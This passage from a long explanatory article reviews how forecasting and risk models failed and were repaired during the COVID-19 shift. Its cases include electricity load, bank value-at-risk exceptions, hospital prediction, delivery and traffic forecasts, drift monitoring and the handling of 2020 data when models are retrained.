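Chen and colleagues also compared operators' published day-ahead forecasts on randomly chosen days. California's operator overestimated demand by 1.28% in April 2019 and 5.39% in April 2020, even though staff had been adjusting the forecasts by hand. Germany's forecasts were 3.51% too low in 2019 and 2.49% too high in 2020, so by this measure the German error was smaller in 2020 and in the opposite direction. These figures combine the model's error with the staff's corrections.

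### Three neural networks in Portugal

To test the models on their own, Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting*, re-ran them on Portugal's national electricity load. They compared three types of neural network that use recent load to predict the load in each of the next day's 96 quarter-hours. An LSTM processes the recent values in order and keeps a running memory. A temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides small filters over past values at wider and wider intervals. N-BEATS is a stack of many blocks, each working on what the earlier ones left unexplained.

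The N-BEATS, LSTM and TCN networks were first trained on data from 2009–2017, tuned on 2018 and tested on 2019. The average error (MAPE) was 2.00% for the best N-BEATS version, 2.09% for the best LSTM and 2.24% for the best TCN, compared with 3.33% for a simpler method that matches recent days with similar past sequences. The best version of each network was then retrained on 2009–2018, validated on 2019 and tested on 2020.

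Most of the networks were less accurate in 2020 despite the extra year of training data. Pelekis and colleagues plot the errors by season but don't list the values. Errors rose markedly in spring and summer. In spring, the LSTM and N-BEATS lost the most accuracy, while the TCN lost much less. Portugal's lockdown ran from 17 March to 3 May, so the spring average combines about seven weeks of lockdown with weeks of looser rules.

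The networks' weights stayed fixed during the test, but their inputs were updated daily. The LSTM and the TCN received the actual load of the past seven days, and N-BEATS that of the past ten. By the end of March these inputs came entirely from lockdown, so a lower level of demand can't fully explain the errors. The French study suggests that the relationship between past and current load also changed. When Obst and colleagues let their model adjust to lockdown, almost all the change was in how it used the load of the day before and the week before. The old model predicted a large rise from Sunday to Monday, and in lockdown that rise shrank. Updating the inputs alone does not correct this kind of change, which is called concept drift.

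Pelekis and colleagues suggest that the TCN lost less accuracy in 2020 because it had underfitted, meaning that it had captured the old patterns less closely and so was less affected when they changed. This is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. The TCN's 2019 error was 0.24 points above the best model's, which could be a sign of underfitting, but overfitting can also increase error on new data. Re-running the three LSTM versions that had larger 2019 errors than the TCN would have been a better test. If a loose fit protects a model, those versions should have lost little accuracy in 2020, and so should the simple pattern-matching method. Pelekis and colleagues re-ran only the best version of each network. They also gave the networks no weather data, so unusual temperatures in 2020 could account for part of the errors.

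### Updating a French model day by day

Obst and colleagues tested ways of updating a model as lockdown data arrived. They started from a generalized additive model, which forecasts electricity load as a sum of separate effects for the weekday, the time of year, the temperature and recent load. They fitted a separate model for each half-hour of the day on data from 2012 to August 2019.

One updating method, the Kalman filter, keeps the shape of each effect but gives it a multiplier. After each day it corrects the multipliers:

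new multiplier = old multiplier + gain × forecast error

The gain is large when the multiplier is uncertain compared with the daily noise, and Obst and colleagues raised that uncertainty sharply on 16 March. In the simplest case, with one multiplier on a constant effect, their settings produce a gain of 1/2 at the first update, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. In the earlier example where demand jumps from 100 to 300, these gains would shrink the gap from 200 units to 40 after four updates, compared with 131 for the exponentially weighted average with a weight of 0.1. The filter reacts quickly after the break and then steadies, which a fixed weight does not allow.

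Fine-tuning adjusts all the model's coefficients instead. It starts from the old values and takes only 50 to 100 small steps to reduce the error on the new data, so the result stays close to the old model. Obst and colleagues also used data from Italy, where lockdown began a week earlier. They fine-tuned an Italian model, scaled the coefficient changes to French load and added them to the French coefficients.

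| Average error (MAPE) | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Refitted multipliers, recent days weighted more | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter, no break | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, break on 16 March | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
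| Fine-tuning on French data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Changes borrowed from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted mix of all methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The Kalman filter with a break cut the first month's error by more than 40%, and from mid-April its error was close to the normal level. The Italian data helped most at the start. On the first two days, the typical error was 1,984 megawatts with that data, 2,674 with the Kalman filter and 3,005 without updating. From mid-April, using the Italian changes made the forecast less accurate than not updating, because Italian consumption recovered faster than French consumption. The Saturday rule forecast poorly on its own, but it was too low when the other methods were too high, so adding it to the mix reduced the first month's error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

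The test was slightly easier than live forecasting. Obst and colleagues used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, which lowers every error in the table but keeps the comparison between methods fair. They also placed the break on 16 March, a day before the official lockdown, because consumption had already changed by then, which a forecaster would not have known that morning.

### Adding data on people's movements

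Chen and colleagues gave a neural network a new input, Apple's and Google's indices of how much people were travelling. These data covered only part of 2020, so the researchers trained the network on several regions together, which let it learn from places at different stages of lockdown. They report that the network outperformed conventional methods more than threefold.

*Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) reports a smaller gain from a correction that used movement data, which improved accuracy by nearly 25–40%, or two to four percentage points. Those ranges imply errors of roughly 8–10% before the correction, about twice the error of EDF's unadjusted model, so the starting model had more room for improvement.

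Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, forecast the load of 13 building complexes in Melbourne and tried adding readings from 42 pedestrian counters. They found that the pedestrian data could help but risked overfitting, and that updating the model mattered more. Lockdown was easier to forecast than the period before it, but only for models that kept learning from each new hourly reading. The fixed models were a weaker baseline than the Portuguese or French models because they had trained on only three months of data.

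### Losses beyond the one-in-a-hundred day

Banks that trade securities estimate their value-at-risk (VaR) every day. VaR is the loss a bank expects to exceed on one trading day in a hundred, or about 2.5 times in 250 trading days. Regulators call each loss larger than the VaR an exception.

The simplest method, historical simulation, applies each daily market move of the past year to today's portfolio and takes a loss between the second and third worst of the 250 results. After a calm year the estimate is low, and a single crash barely changes it. A GARCH model reacts faster because it updates the variance of returns every day:

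tomorrow's variance = constant + α × (today's move)² + β × today's variance

Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, estimated α at 0.29 and β at 0.59 on data up to 6 March 2020. If a portfolio usually moves by 1% a day, its VaR under a bell curve is 2.3%. After a 5% fall, a GARCH model with these estimates raises the VaR to about 6.5%. By 28 March the estimate of α had risen to 0.39, which would have put the VaR after the same fall at about 7.5%. Abboud and colleagues interpreted the rise in α as a change in how markets behaved, although it is about as large as the estimates' standard errors.

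In the first quarter of 2020, nine systemically important banks in the United States had 57 exceptions, an average of 6.3 each, compared with a normal rate of about 0.6. If exceptions were independent and occurred at the normal rate, a bank would have six or more in fewer than one quarter in 20,000. The French bank BNP Paribas had nine, more than it had during the entire global financial crisis, according to Risk.net's *BNP incurs nine VAR breaches in Q1*. BNP Paribas had two when an American tariff announcement shook markets in April 2025.

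Exceptions that come close together are more dangerous than the same number spread over a year, because a bank can lose its capital before it has time to react. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) points out that the traditional regulatory test only counts exceptions, so it misses this clustering.

### Were the banks' models at fault?

Abboud and colleagues re-ran standard VaR models over the same quarter on a portfolio of equal parts shares, government bonds and corporate bonds.

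| Model | Exceptions, first quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 9 |
| Historical simulation, data a week old | 9 |
| GARCH, coefficients updated daily | 6 |
| GARCH, coefficients from 2019 | 9 |
| GARCH, coefficients from 2019, data a week old | 11 |

They conclude that unusual markets caused the exceptions more than poor models did, since the banks averaged 6.3, close to the best model's average. Peter Quell, who heads portfolio modelling at DZ Bank, instead blames regulatory VaR systems that needed too much training data to adapt quickly. The re-run supports part of each view. A model that adapted faster would have avoided a third of the exceptions that historical simulation produced, but the remaining six were still about ten times the normal number.

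Matching the benchmark doesn't show that a bank's model is sound, because both use data from the same calm year. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that banks tend to set their VaR too high, which would have reduced their exceptions in March. They were also Federal Reserve economists defending the reasoning behind their own institution's decision.

*Volatility Sensitive Bayesian Estimation of Portfolio VaR and CVaR* (2022) found that models with changing volatility had a clear advantage in 2020. In the calmer markets of 2019, all the methods performed similarly, except that one of the changing-volatility models, a GARCH variant, underestimated the risk of many portfolios at the 99% level.

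### Regulators suspend the penalty

Under American rules, a bank multiplies its VaR by at least 3 to calculate part of its required capital. The multiplier rises to 3.4 with five exceptions in 250 days, to 3.5 with six and to 4 with ten or more. The increase is meant to make banks with poor models hold more capital, but in a crash it raises requirements just as banks are losing money. Without relief, the exceptions of early 2020 would have added $3.3 billion to banks' required market-risk capital, or 9% of the resulting total.

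American regulators first capped the multipliers at their end-of-2019 values and later excluded all exceptions from 6 to 27 March. *PRA statements on approach to VAR back-testing exceptions and exposure value* (Vester and Lovegrove, 2020) reports that Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks temporarily offset the increase. The ECB (2020) let banks reduce a part of the requirement that supervisors set, so that banks would keep trading with customers. These decisions kept capital available, but they also removed the penalty for underestimating risk in the weeks when the underestimates were largest.

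At the Dutch bank ABN Amro, six exceptions raised the multiplier from 3 to 3.5, and the market-risk charge rose 57% in three months, according to Risk.net's *Six VAR breaches at ABN Amro in Q1*. The higher multiplier alone would have raised the charge by about 17%. Most of the rest presumably came from higher estimates of risk.

### A hospital model that improved

The pandemic did not make every model worse. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied a model, trained on admissions from 2013 to 2017, that predicts which patients at the University of Michigan's hospital will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterial gut infection. Its AUC was 0.778 for the year to June 2020 and 0.783 when they re-ran it on the following year. That gain is far smaller than the margin of error of about 0.03 either way, and the earlier year included the first months of the pandemic.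 A month-by-month comparison also showed generally higher scores during the pandemic.

Ötles and colleagues suggest that the task had become easier. Stricter precautions may have kept some patients from catching the infection in the hospital, leaving a larger share of cases in people who already carried the bacterium. The model can predict those cases by identifying vulnerable patients, without also estimating their exposure. This is a hypothesis, since the researchers did not count the two kinds of case separately.

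The model's probabilities became less accurate, although it still ranked patients about as well. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better), rose from 0.163 to 0.186. Always predicting the actual infection rate of 0.7% would have scored 0.007, so the model was useful mainly for ranking patients.

### Re-runs and live use

Ötles and colleagues also ran the model live during the second year, and its AUC was 0.767, compared with 0.783 in the re-run. The live system received patient records before staff had completed or corrected them, and it failed to run on ten days. The difference is within the margin of error, but it is three times the gain in AUC between the two years. A re-run on completed and corrected records can therefore make a deployed model look better than it was.

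Re-running a model can show how large its error was, how long the error lasted and which method would have reduced it, but not what people did with the predictions. EDF's experts corrected the forecasts by hand in the first weeks of lockdown, so the forecasts its planners used did not have the 4.83% error of the unadjusted French model. In Michigan, the researchers hid the live scores from clinical staff, so even that trial does not show how doctors would have responded.

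In banking, the official count of exceptions assumes that a bank keeps the previous day's portfolio unchanged. In March 2020, traders kept buying and selling, and customers traded more than usual. Abboud and colleagues found that the largest banks earned more from new trades than they lost on existing positions, so they made money from trading in the month their risk models failed most often.

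## How companies noticed the failures and repaired the models

Grid operators and trading banks score their models every day, but many companies did not, so in March 2020 they noticed failures in other ways. Etsy learned of its search problem when its chief executive typed in a query, and Instacart saw a business metric fall. Deciding what to do was harder than noticing the failures, because a broken model and an unusual market produce many of the same symptoms.

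### From the first complaint to the first outcome

The fastest warnings came from people, as at Etsy. Complaints don't require monitoring software, but people complain only about errors they can see. A shopper can spot a Halloween costume among the face masks, but borrowers don't tell a bank that it has charged them too little interest.

Companies already collect business metrics, such as the share of ordered items that Instacart's shoppers found or the share of payments that a card issuer refuses, and these are available within hours or days. But they reflect everything else that affects the business as well as the model's errors, as Instacart's did when shelves were empty.

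A company can also compare the data now reaching the model with the training data. This comparison doesn't require knowing outcomes and can run every hour. In practice, how quickly companies noticed a problem depended on how often they ran reports, and in 2020 Visa was still advising card issuers to move from monthly reports to weekly or daily ones.

Measuring accuracy is the most direct check, but it can't be done until the labels, the actual outcomes, are known. One test case in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) is a model that predicts which customers of a music service will leave. It scores each subscription a week before expiry, and a customer counts as lost after 30 days without renewing, so the label arrives 37 days after the prediction. The table applies that delay and others to predictions made on 16 March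 2020.

| What the model predicts | Label delay | First full check |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a grocery item is on the shelf | Hours | 16 March 2020 |
| The next day's electricity load | One or two days | 18 March 2020 |
| A purchase within 30 days of a click | 30 days | 15 April 2020 |
| A cancelled subscription | 37 days | 22 April 2020 |
| A loan 90 days behind within two years | 24 months | March 2022 |

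Lenders normally shorten the wait by watching for first missed payments. In 2020 payment relief took away that early sign as well.

### What the population stability index measures

Until labels arrive, banks rely mostly on the population stability index, which compares the shares of cases in each category at two dates:

index = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

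If online purchases rise from 20% to 60% of a card issuer's transactions and shop purchases fall from 80% to 40%, the population stability index is 0.72. The online category contributes 0.4 × ln 3, or 0.44, and the shop category contributes −0.4 × ln 0.5, or 0.28.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023, revised December 2025) traces the index and its usual alarm levels to a 1994 work on credit scoring by Lewis. In his example, a value below 0.10 calls for no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. The value of 0.72 is nearly three times that top threshold.

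The reporting schedule could still have delayed the warning. If online purchases jumped to 60% of transactions on 16 March and the number of transactions stayed level, they made up 41% of the month's total. The index for March is then 0.21, which calls only for investigation. An issuer that reported monthly would have seen the index pass 0.25 at the beginning of May, when it had April's figures, while one that reported weekly would have seen 0.72 on 23 March.

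Potgieter and colleagues object that the alarm levels ignore sample size. Even if nothing has changed, chance produces an index of roughly the number of categories minus one, divided by the number of cases. For 50 borrowers in ten risk grades that is 0.18, and in their simulations 24% of such samples exceeded 0.25. With two categories and 10,000 payments, chance contributes only about 0.0001, so the issuer's 0.72 reflects a real change. They also object that the rule misses moderate shifts in larger samples, because with 500 cases a true index of 0.10 almost never produced a reading above 0.25. That criticism is weaker, since Lewis's rule calls only for an investigation at 0.10.

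Their replacement lets a bank choose in advance the largest change it will tolerate in any category's share, such as five percentage points, and sets the alarm according to the sample size. This helps with small portfolios and slow drift, but it would have made no difference in March 2020, when a 40-point jump exceeded any sensible limit.

The index shows that the inputs have changed, but not whether the predictions have got worse. Suppose a fraud model predicts 40 frauds per 10,000 online payments and 10 per 10,000 payments in shops. If the share of payments recorded as online rises from 20% to 60%, its overall prediction rises from 16 to 28 frauds per 10,000 payments.

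| What happened | Index | Frauds predicted per 10,000 | Actual frauds per 10,000 | Suitable repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers moved online, and each channel kept its fraud rate | 0.72 | 28 | 28 | None |
| Customers moved online and suffered no more fraud than they had in shops | 0.72 | 28 | 16 | Refit the model |
| A software fault recorded shop payments as online | 0.72 | 28 | 16 | Correct the records |
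| Nobody moved, but online fraud doubled | 0 | 16 | 24 | Refit the model |

A model with a stability index of 0.72 may need no repair. If its predictions are bad, the right response may be to refit the model, or to fix the data and leave the model alone. If only the behaviour of criminals changes, the index stays at zero while the model misses a third of the fraud. In *The Population Accuracy Index* (2019), Taplin and Hunt had already listed several disadvantages of the stability index, which they call an industry standard, and proposed a replacement based on prediction accuracy.

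### Repairs and their costs

Companies had about seven ways to respond, and some used several together.

| Repair | When it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter training window | Old cases mislead and new ones are plentiful | Noisier estimates and no record of the seasons |
| More frequent scoring | Inputs change by the hour | Computing bills, while the learned relations stay as they were |
| New inputs, such as lockdown dates or mobility | A measurable outside cause drives demand | Someone has to forecast the new input too |
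| Manual overrides | Staff know of a change before the data show it | Staff time, and no record of how the model would have done |
| Simple rules in place of the model | Decisions can't wait for a repair | Differences between customers disappear |
| Separate models by region or period | Groups have begun to behave differently | Each model has less data |
| Switching the model off | Its predictions are worse than none | Someone has to decide when to switch it on again |

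Splitting the data makes each model's estimates less precise. If a company replaces one national model with ten regional ones, each trained on a tenth of the data, the standard error of each estimate rises by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. Overrides can range from Featurespace's adjustment for garden equipment and power tools to the airlines' decision to turn off their forecasts. A company that wants to switch to a backup model needs to have one ready. *The Silent Problem* (Bennett, Balusu and colleagues, 2022), a paper from a healthcare data company, compares backup models to stockpiles of protective equipment, which cost money even in years without an emergency.

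Hollister advised companies to have someone who knew the trade diagnose the problem, even if that person didn't understand the algorithm. That person should ask whether the training data still described current conditions and whether the design left out some new influence. Her example of a sensible repair was Facebook's handling of false claims about COVID, in which fact-checkers identified a claim and software then looked for variations of it. She thought retraining was worthwhile there because such claims would probably change slowly and were already producing a lot of data. She gave no figures for how well it worked.

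*Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* (Cai, 2020), published by the American food-delivery company DoorDash on 15 September 2020, gives a more detailed account. It describes a model that forecast orders for each region and half-hour so that the company could offer drivers extra pay before a shortage. When restrictions began, the model severely underpredicted demand, then partly recovered without intervention. Cai, an engineering intern that summer, attributes the error to the model having learned that people eat out more from March to May. But the model used only eight weeks of training data, which would not normally include an earlier spring, so the sudden jump in orders seems enough to explain the error.

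Giving less weight to data from before the pandemic, which Cai had expected to help, made no difference or made the forecasts worse. So did giving less weight to the volatile first weeks of restrictions. Lengthening the training window from eight weeks to a year improved the forecasts significantly, as did replacing the raw date with the day of the week and the time of day with the distance from mealtimes.

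DoorDash judged the model by the share of each day's orders that came from slots where the forecast had been too high, and it wanted this share to stay within a set range. In a three-week test, the share was in range 95% of the time with the new model and 67% with the old one, which matches 20 and 14 days out of 21. The variance of the share fell from 7.9% to 2.8%. These are good results, but the test was short, and the new model differed from the old one in its window, inputs and settings, so the longer window may explain only part of the gain. DoorDash then sent half of its prediction traffic to the new model, but Cai gives no business results from that trial.

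*Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020), a company post of 3 September, explains that Google Maps predicts traffic by combining live conditions with the usual speeds on each road. On one Californian freeway, the usual speed was 65 miles an hour in the early morning and 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. Worldwide traffic fell by up to half when lockdowns started. If the freeway had emptied, a ten-mile drive in the late afternoon would have taken about nine minutes, but a prediction based on the old speeds would have been 30 to 40 minutes. Live data correct this error for a driver already on that stretch, but help much less for one who will reach it in 50 minutes.

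Google therefore changed its models to favour patterns from the last two to four weeks over anything older. Lau describes the change as recent but gives no accuracy figure for it. His post reports that predicted arrival times had been consistently accurate for over 97% of trips, and that a partnership with the AI laboratory DeepMind had reduced the remaining errors, but neither result measures the effect of favouring recent data. The drawback is that two weeks of data include only two Monday afternoons. The resulting loss of accuracy is small on a busy road, where each afternoon's data averages many drivers, but could be large on a country lane.

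DoorDash gained from old data and Google wanted less of it, probably because their models used it differently. DoorDash's inputs included demand a few days and two weeks earlier, so its forecast rose with recent orders whatever the training window. A year of data gave the model more examples of how past and present demand are related. Google used historical speeds in the prediction itself, so outdated speeds directly affected the predicted arrival time.

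### Why automatic retraining was not enough

Regular refitting should in principle repair a model without anyone's help, but in the spring of 2020 models had too little new data to learn from. After a week of lockdown, a DoorDash region had one example of each of the week's 336 half-hours, and that week made up an eighth of an eight-week training window. A company that tests refitted models on held-out days before using them has to set aside some of those few new days for the test.

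Behaviour also kept changing, so a model refitted in April could be out of date by May. Robitzki quotes the advertising consultant Cline on optimizing for toilet paper one week and for puzzles or gym equipment the next. At Airbnb, guests turned from cities to the countryside and hosts adapted their listings to suit them. Katz describes how these changes then attracted new kinds of traveller.

Cai compared a model fitted to data from before the pandemic with one fitted to pandemic data, and found that past orders pushed the second model's forecasts higher. He thinks it had learned that new demand tends to be well above old demand, and that this often made its forecasts too high once growth slowed. Removing some of the past-demand inputs made the forecasts worse, so there was no easy way to correct the problem without losing useful information.

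Reopening brought a second shift. Suppose demand for a product rises from 100 to 300 on 16 March, then falls to 180 when shops reopen on 1 June. A forecast that averages the past eight weeks and is refitted every week would be too low until 11 May, right for three weeks, and then too high until 27 July. It would be right for only three of those 19 weeks, even though the retraining system never malfunctions. With a two-week window it would be right for 15 weeks, but it would be noisier throughout.

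Human judgement could shorten this delay because people knew the reopening dates in advance. DoorDash argues in another post that good forecasting includes human input as part of the model, since historical data alone are not enough to predict demand.

### Testing a live model without fresh outcomes

More recent research tries to estimate how much a model has worsened before the outcomes of new cases are known. Leest and colleagues adjust older cases with known outcomes to match current conditions, then test the model on them. If the customers have changed, they use importance weighting, which gives more weight to the older cases that resemble today's. For example, if online payments rose from 20% to 60% of a card issuer's transactions, each old online payment would count three times as much and each old shop payment half as much. If a software fault has changed the records, they reproduce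 the fault in the old data, for example by deleting customers' ages as often as the live system now loses them.

How well importance weighting works depends on which of the two causes is responsible. In one demonstration, Leest and colleagues estimated the F1 score of the subscription model. When customers' behaviour had changed, importance weighting was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. When a fault had instead filled in zeros for half the customers' activity, importance weighting was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. Across 12 public data sets with simulated missing records, the combined method's estimates of model accuracy were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting and 3.4 for assuming no change.

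The method also estimates how much each repair would improve the model. In a 12-week simulation with the subscription data, Leest and colleagues introduced five faults. In week 6, a broken link to the customer profiles affected many records, but fixing it would have helped little, while an error in the payment types that looked smaller did the most harm. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in the model's accuracy. The share of customers leaving had nearly doubled in a week, for reasons Leest and colleagues could not establish.

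That miss is the study's closest parallel to what happened in March 2020. The method assumes that similar customers still behave as they used to and that the older data include cases like today's. For the card issuer whose customers moved online and suffered no more fraud than before, it would have estimated 28 frauds per 10,000 payments. That matches the model's prediction, so the method would not have revealed the error.

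Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, monitor how much each input adds to or subtracts from a model's predictions. They train a second model to distinguish the contributions in old data from those in new data, and if it does no better than guessing, the live model is using its inputs as before. Changes in inputs that the model doesn't use have no effect on this test, whereas they would cause a false alarm in a stability index. The method can also detect a new relation between two inputs when each looks normal by itself. In a simulated example, the contributions had clearly shifted although separate tests of the two inputs found no significant change. But Mougan and colleagues state that no method that works without labels, including theirs, can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, and they give buying behaviour before, during and after the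 pandemic as an example. The subset scanning that Garg and colleagues tried on airline bookings has the same limit.

These tools could have detected some of the problems of March 2020. Input monitors would have flagged booking totals far below any in an airline's records, the move to online payment, and the surge of first-time customers, but they would have missed the unpaid loans that lenders reported as current.

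A company with dozens of models needed to know which to repair first. It couldn't use a stability index to rank them, because the index was above its alarm level for nearly all of them. An estimate of each model's lost accuracy could have ranked them where customers had changed in number or kind but not in behaviour. For groceries and electricity, the real outcomes arrived so soon that the estimate was hardly needed. Loans had the longest wait for outcomes, but the estimate would have relied on repayment records from before payment relief.

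## What to do with 2020 data when a model is retrained

After a company repaired a model, the 2020 records stayed in its database and were used again each time the model was retrained. Suppose a shop sold 100 garden chairs in April 2018, 100 in April 2019 and 20 in April 2020, when it was closed for most of the month. A model that averages the three Aprils forecasts 73 for the next April, which is 27% too low if the shop is open as usual and sells 100 again.

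Data from 2020 distort the forecast range more than the forecast itself. Analysts usually base the range on the square root of the mean squared error, which measures the typical size of past errors. If 34 of the last 36 monthly errors were about 2 units and the other two were 50, the squares add up to 34 × 4 + 2 × 2,500, or 5,136, and the two large errors account for 97% of that sum. The typical error comes out at 11.9 instead of 2, which makes the range about six times as wide. A shop that sets its safety stock from this figure will hold about six times the reserve it needs.

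Squaring also distorts the relations a model learns. Suppose an analyst predicts next month's change in sales as b times this month's change. The usual estimate is

b = sum of (this month's change × next month's change) ÷ sum of (this month's change)²

In this example, a model predicts each month's change in sales as b times the previous month's change. Least squares sets b to the sum of the products of consecutive changes divided by the sum of the squared changes. Over 100 ordinary months, these sums are 30 and 100, so b is 0.3. Sales then fall by 50 in one month, rise by 30 in the next and hardly move afterwards. Refitting the model with these months included changes the sums to 30 − 1,500 and 100 + 2,500 + 900, so b becomes −0.42. The old model predicted that 30% of each change would carry over into the next month, while the refitted model predicts that 42% of it will reverse, even in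 ordinary months.

### Six treatments

The last column of the table gives each treatment's forecast for the shop's next April.

| Treatment | Assumption | When it fails | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Months like April 2020 will recur as often as in the records | The shock was a one-off | 73 |
| Drop the period | It holds no useful information | Habits changed for good, or another shock comes | 100 |
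| Mark it with an indicator variable | The effect began and ended on known dates | The effect lingers | 100 |
| Down-weight it, here to a tenth | It is partly informative | The analyst picks the wrong weight | 96 |
| Let the error size vary over time | Surprises grew, but the relations held | The relations changed | About 100 |
| Start afresh after it | Old habits will not return | They do return, or new data are scarce | Sales in the first April afterwards |

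An indicator variable is an input that equals 1 during the lockdown and 0 otherwise. In the example, the fitted rule is sales = 100 − 80 × lockdown. The forecast for a normal April is the same as if the analyst had dropped 2020, but the model also includes an estimate of a lockdown's effect, based on a single case.

An analyst can add a separate indicator for each month of the crisis and choose how much of that month's surprise it absorbs. Absorbing all of it has the same effect as dropping the months, and absorbing none has the same effect as keeping them. *Pandemic Priors*, a paper on economic forecasting, found that the best setting discounted most, but not all, of the information from the pandemic months.

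A measured input can replace the 0 or 1. Ng (2021), in *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19*, used indicators of the pandemic as controls. With these controls, the economy's responses to other shocks looked similar before and after COVID. The drawback, as with Bol.com's index of restrictions, is that someone has to forecast the input first.

Down-weighting the two rows that contain the fall and the rebound as inputs almost completely corrects the distorted b. If those rows count for 1/2,500 of an ordinary month, b is 0.29. But less weight is not always better, as DoorDash found with data from the first weeks of restrictions.

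Training only on new data is the most drastic choice, and a highly seasonal business needs at least a year of it to cover every month. The new data can also be misleading, as lenders found when they fitted models to borrowers on payment relief.

Deleting the 2020 rows from a training table can also leave their unusual values in later rows. If one input is "sales in the same week last year", the rows for spring 2021 still contain the spring 2020 figures as inputs. If sales had fallen to a fifth of normal in spring 2020, a return to normal in 2021 looks like fivefold growth.

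### Drop the months or rescale them?

Economists discussed these choices openly because the pandemic disrupted one of their standard tools within weeks. A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts each of several economic series, such as unemployment and prices, from the recent values of all of them. In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) fitted one to monthly American data from December 1988 to May 2020. Unemployment rose by ten percentage points in April 2020, about a hundred times its usual monthly change. When they treated the last three months as ordinary data, the estimated response of the economy to a rise in unemployment became explosive.

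They therefore let the size of the forecast errors jump:

error in month t = s × ordinary error

Lenza and Primiceri set the scale s to 1 before March 2020 and estimated it separately from the data for March, April and May, getting about 17, 70 and 20. Dividing a month's figures by s gives that month a weight of 1/s², so April 2020 counted about 1/4,900 as much as an ordinary month. With these weights, the estimated relations were very similar to those from data ending in February 2020. They concluded that dropping the three months was acceptable for estimating relations but not for forecasting, because it "vastly underestimates uncertainty" about the months ahead.

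Their own ranges depended on how quickly they assumed volatility would subside. They had no data beyond May 2020, so they expected the excess of s over 1 to shrink by about 20% a month. Starting from 20 in May 2020, s is still about 5 in December and 3 in March 2021, a year after the shock. They judged the other set of ranges too narrow before anyone could compare either set with outcomes.

From April 2020 to August 2021, Schorfheide and Song published forecasts at the end of every month from a VAR with eleven American series, fitted to data that stopped in January 2020. *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (2021) compares these forecasts with the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Philadelphia Fed conducts every quarter.

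The model did badly at first. At the end of April it predicted that output would fall by 2.8% in the second quarter and that unemployment would average 5.2%. The actual figures were 9.4% and 13.1%. A month later, starting from April's data, it predicted that unemployment would stay above 13% until the end of 2021, but the rate fell below 6% during that time. From July 2020 its forecasts were generally as good as the survey's or better.

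The May forecast shows that dropping the strange months from the fitting doesn't remove their effect, because a forecast still starts from the latest values. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, explain this with a model of one series, whose forecast h months ahead is πʰ times the latest value. If π is 0.9 and the latest value is 50 below normal, the forecast for six months ahead is still 27 below normal, however well the analyst has estimated π. Refitting on all the data was worse, though. It put output in late 2020 more than 40% below its December 2019 level, compared with about 20% for the old fit.

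In 2021 Schorfheide and Song compared four ways of handling the 2020 data: using all the data, using data only to January 2020, leaving out March to June 2020, and applying the rescaling proposed by Lenza and Primiceri. The central forecasts were mostly similar. Rescaling gave by far the widest forecast ranges, and the range for output looked unreasonable because the estimated scale was shrinking too slowly. Schorfheide and Song recommended leaving out March to June 2020 and keeping all later data. In the published version of their paper (2022), Lenza and Primiceri give a milder warning that ignoring the pandemic data "may underestimate uncertainty".

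Schorfheide and Song's results don't settle the dispute in favour of dropping the 2020 data. They had only 17 monthly forecasts from one recovery, too few for summary statistics, so they compared the forecasts using charts. Some of their forecast ranges were also too narrow. Unemployment fell faster than the 90% range from July 2020 allowed, and both their model and the survey missed the rise in inflation in 2021. Dropping the data worked well for output and jobs partly because the economy returned to something like its old path.

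Both of these treatments require the analyst to know when the strange period began. Carriero and colleagues built a model that estimates this from the data. It gives each series a slowly changing level of volatility and a multiplier that is 1 in most months and between 2 and 20 in a few. Their preferred version also allows smaller, more frequent outliers. They tested it on 16 monthly American series going back to 1959.

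Using data up to April 2020, a model with a constant error size predicted that payroll employment would fall by about another 11% in May. The paper's preferred version predicted a fall of 1.7%, and a simpler model with slowly changing volatility predicted a fall of 1.5%. (These are monthly equivalents of the annual rates in the paper.) Employment rose in May, so all three models got the direction wrong.

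The outlier multiplier mattered more in the months that followed. Without it, the simpler model had to treat the jump in volatility as lasting. Its volatility estimate for payroll growth rose from below 10 to nearly 60 in April and was still around 20 in September. In the preferred version, the lasting part of volatility peaked at about 12. Its forecast ranges were therefore noticeably narrower than the simpler model's, though those for late 2020 were still wider than before the pandemic.

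Carriero and colleagues scored each model by the probability its one-month-ahead forecasts gave to the actual outcomes from March 2020 to February 2021. The two versions with outlier multipliers did best. A version that treated extreme values as missing did far worse than the simpler model. This kind of score heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to an extreme month, the weakness Lenza and Primiceri had warned about. Without March to June 2020, the outlier versions scored about the same as the simpler model, so their advantage that year came almost entirely from those four months. In forecasts for 1975 to 2017, the preferred version was modestly more accurate than the simpler model.

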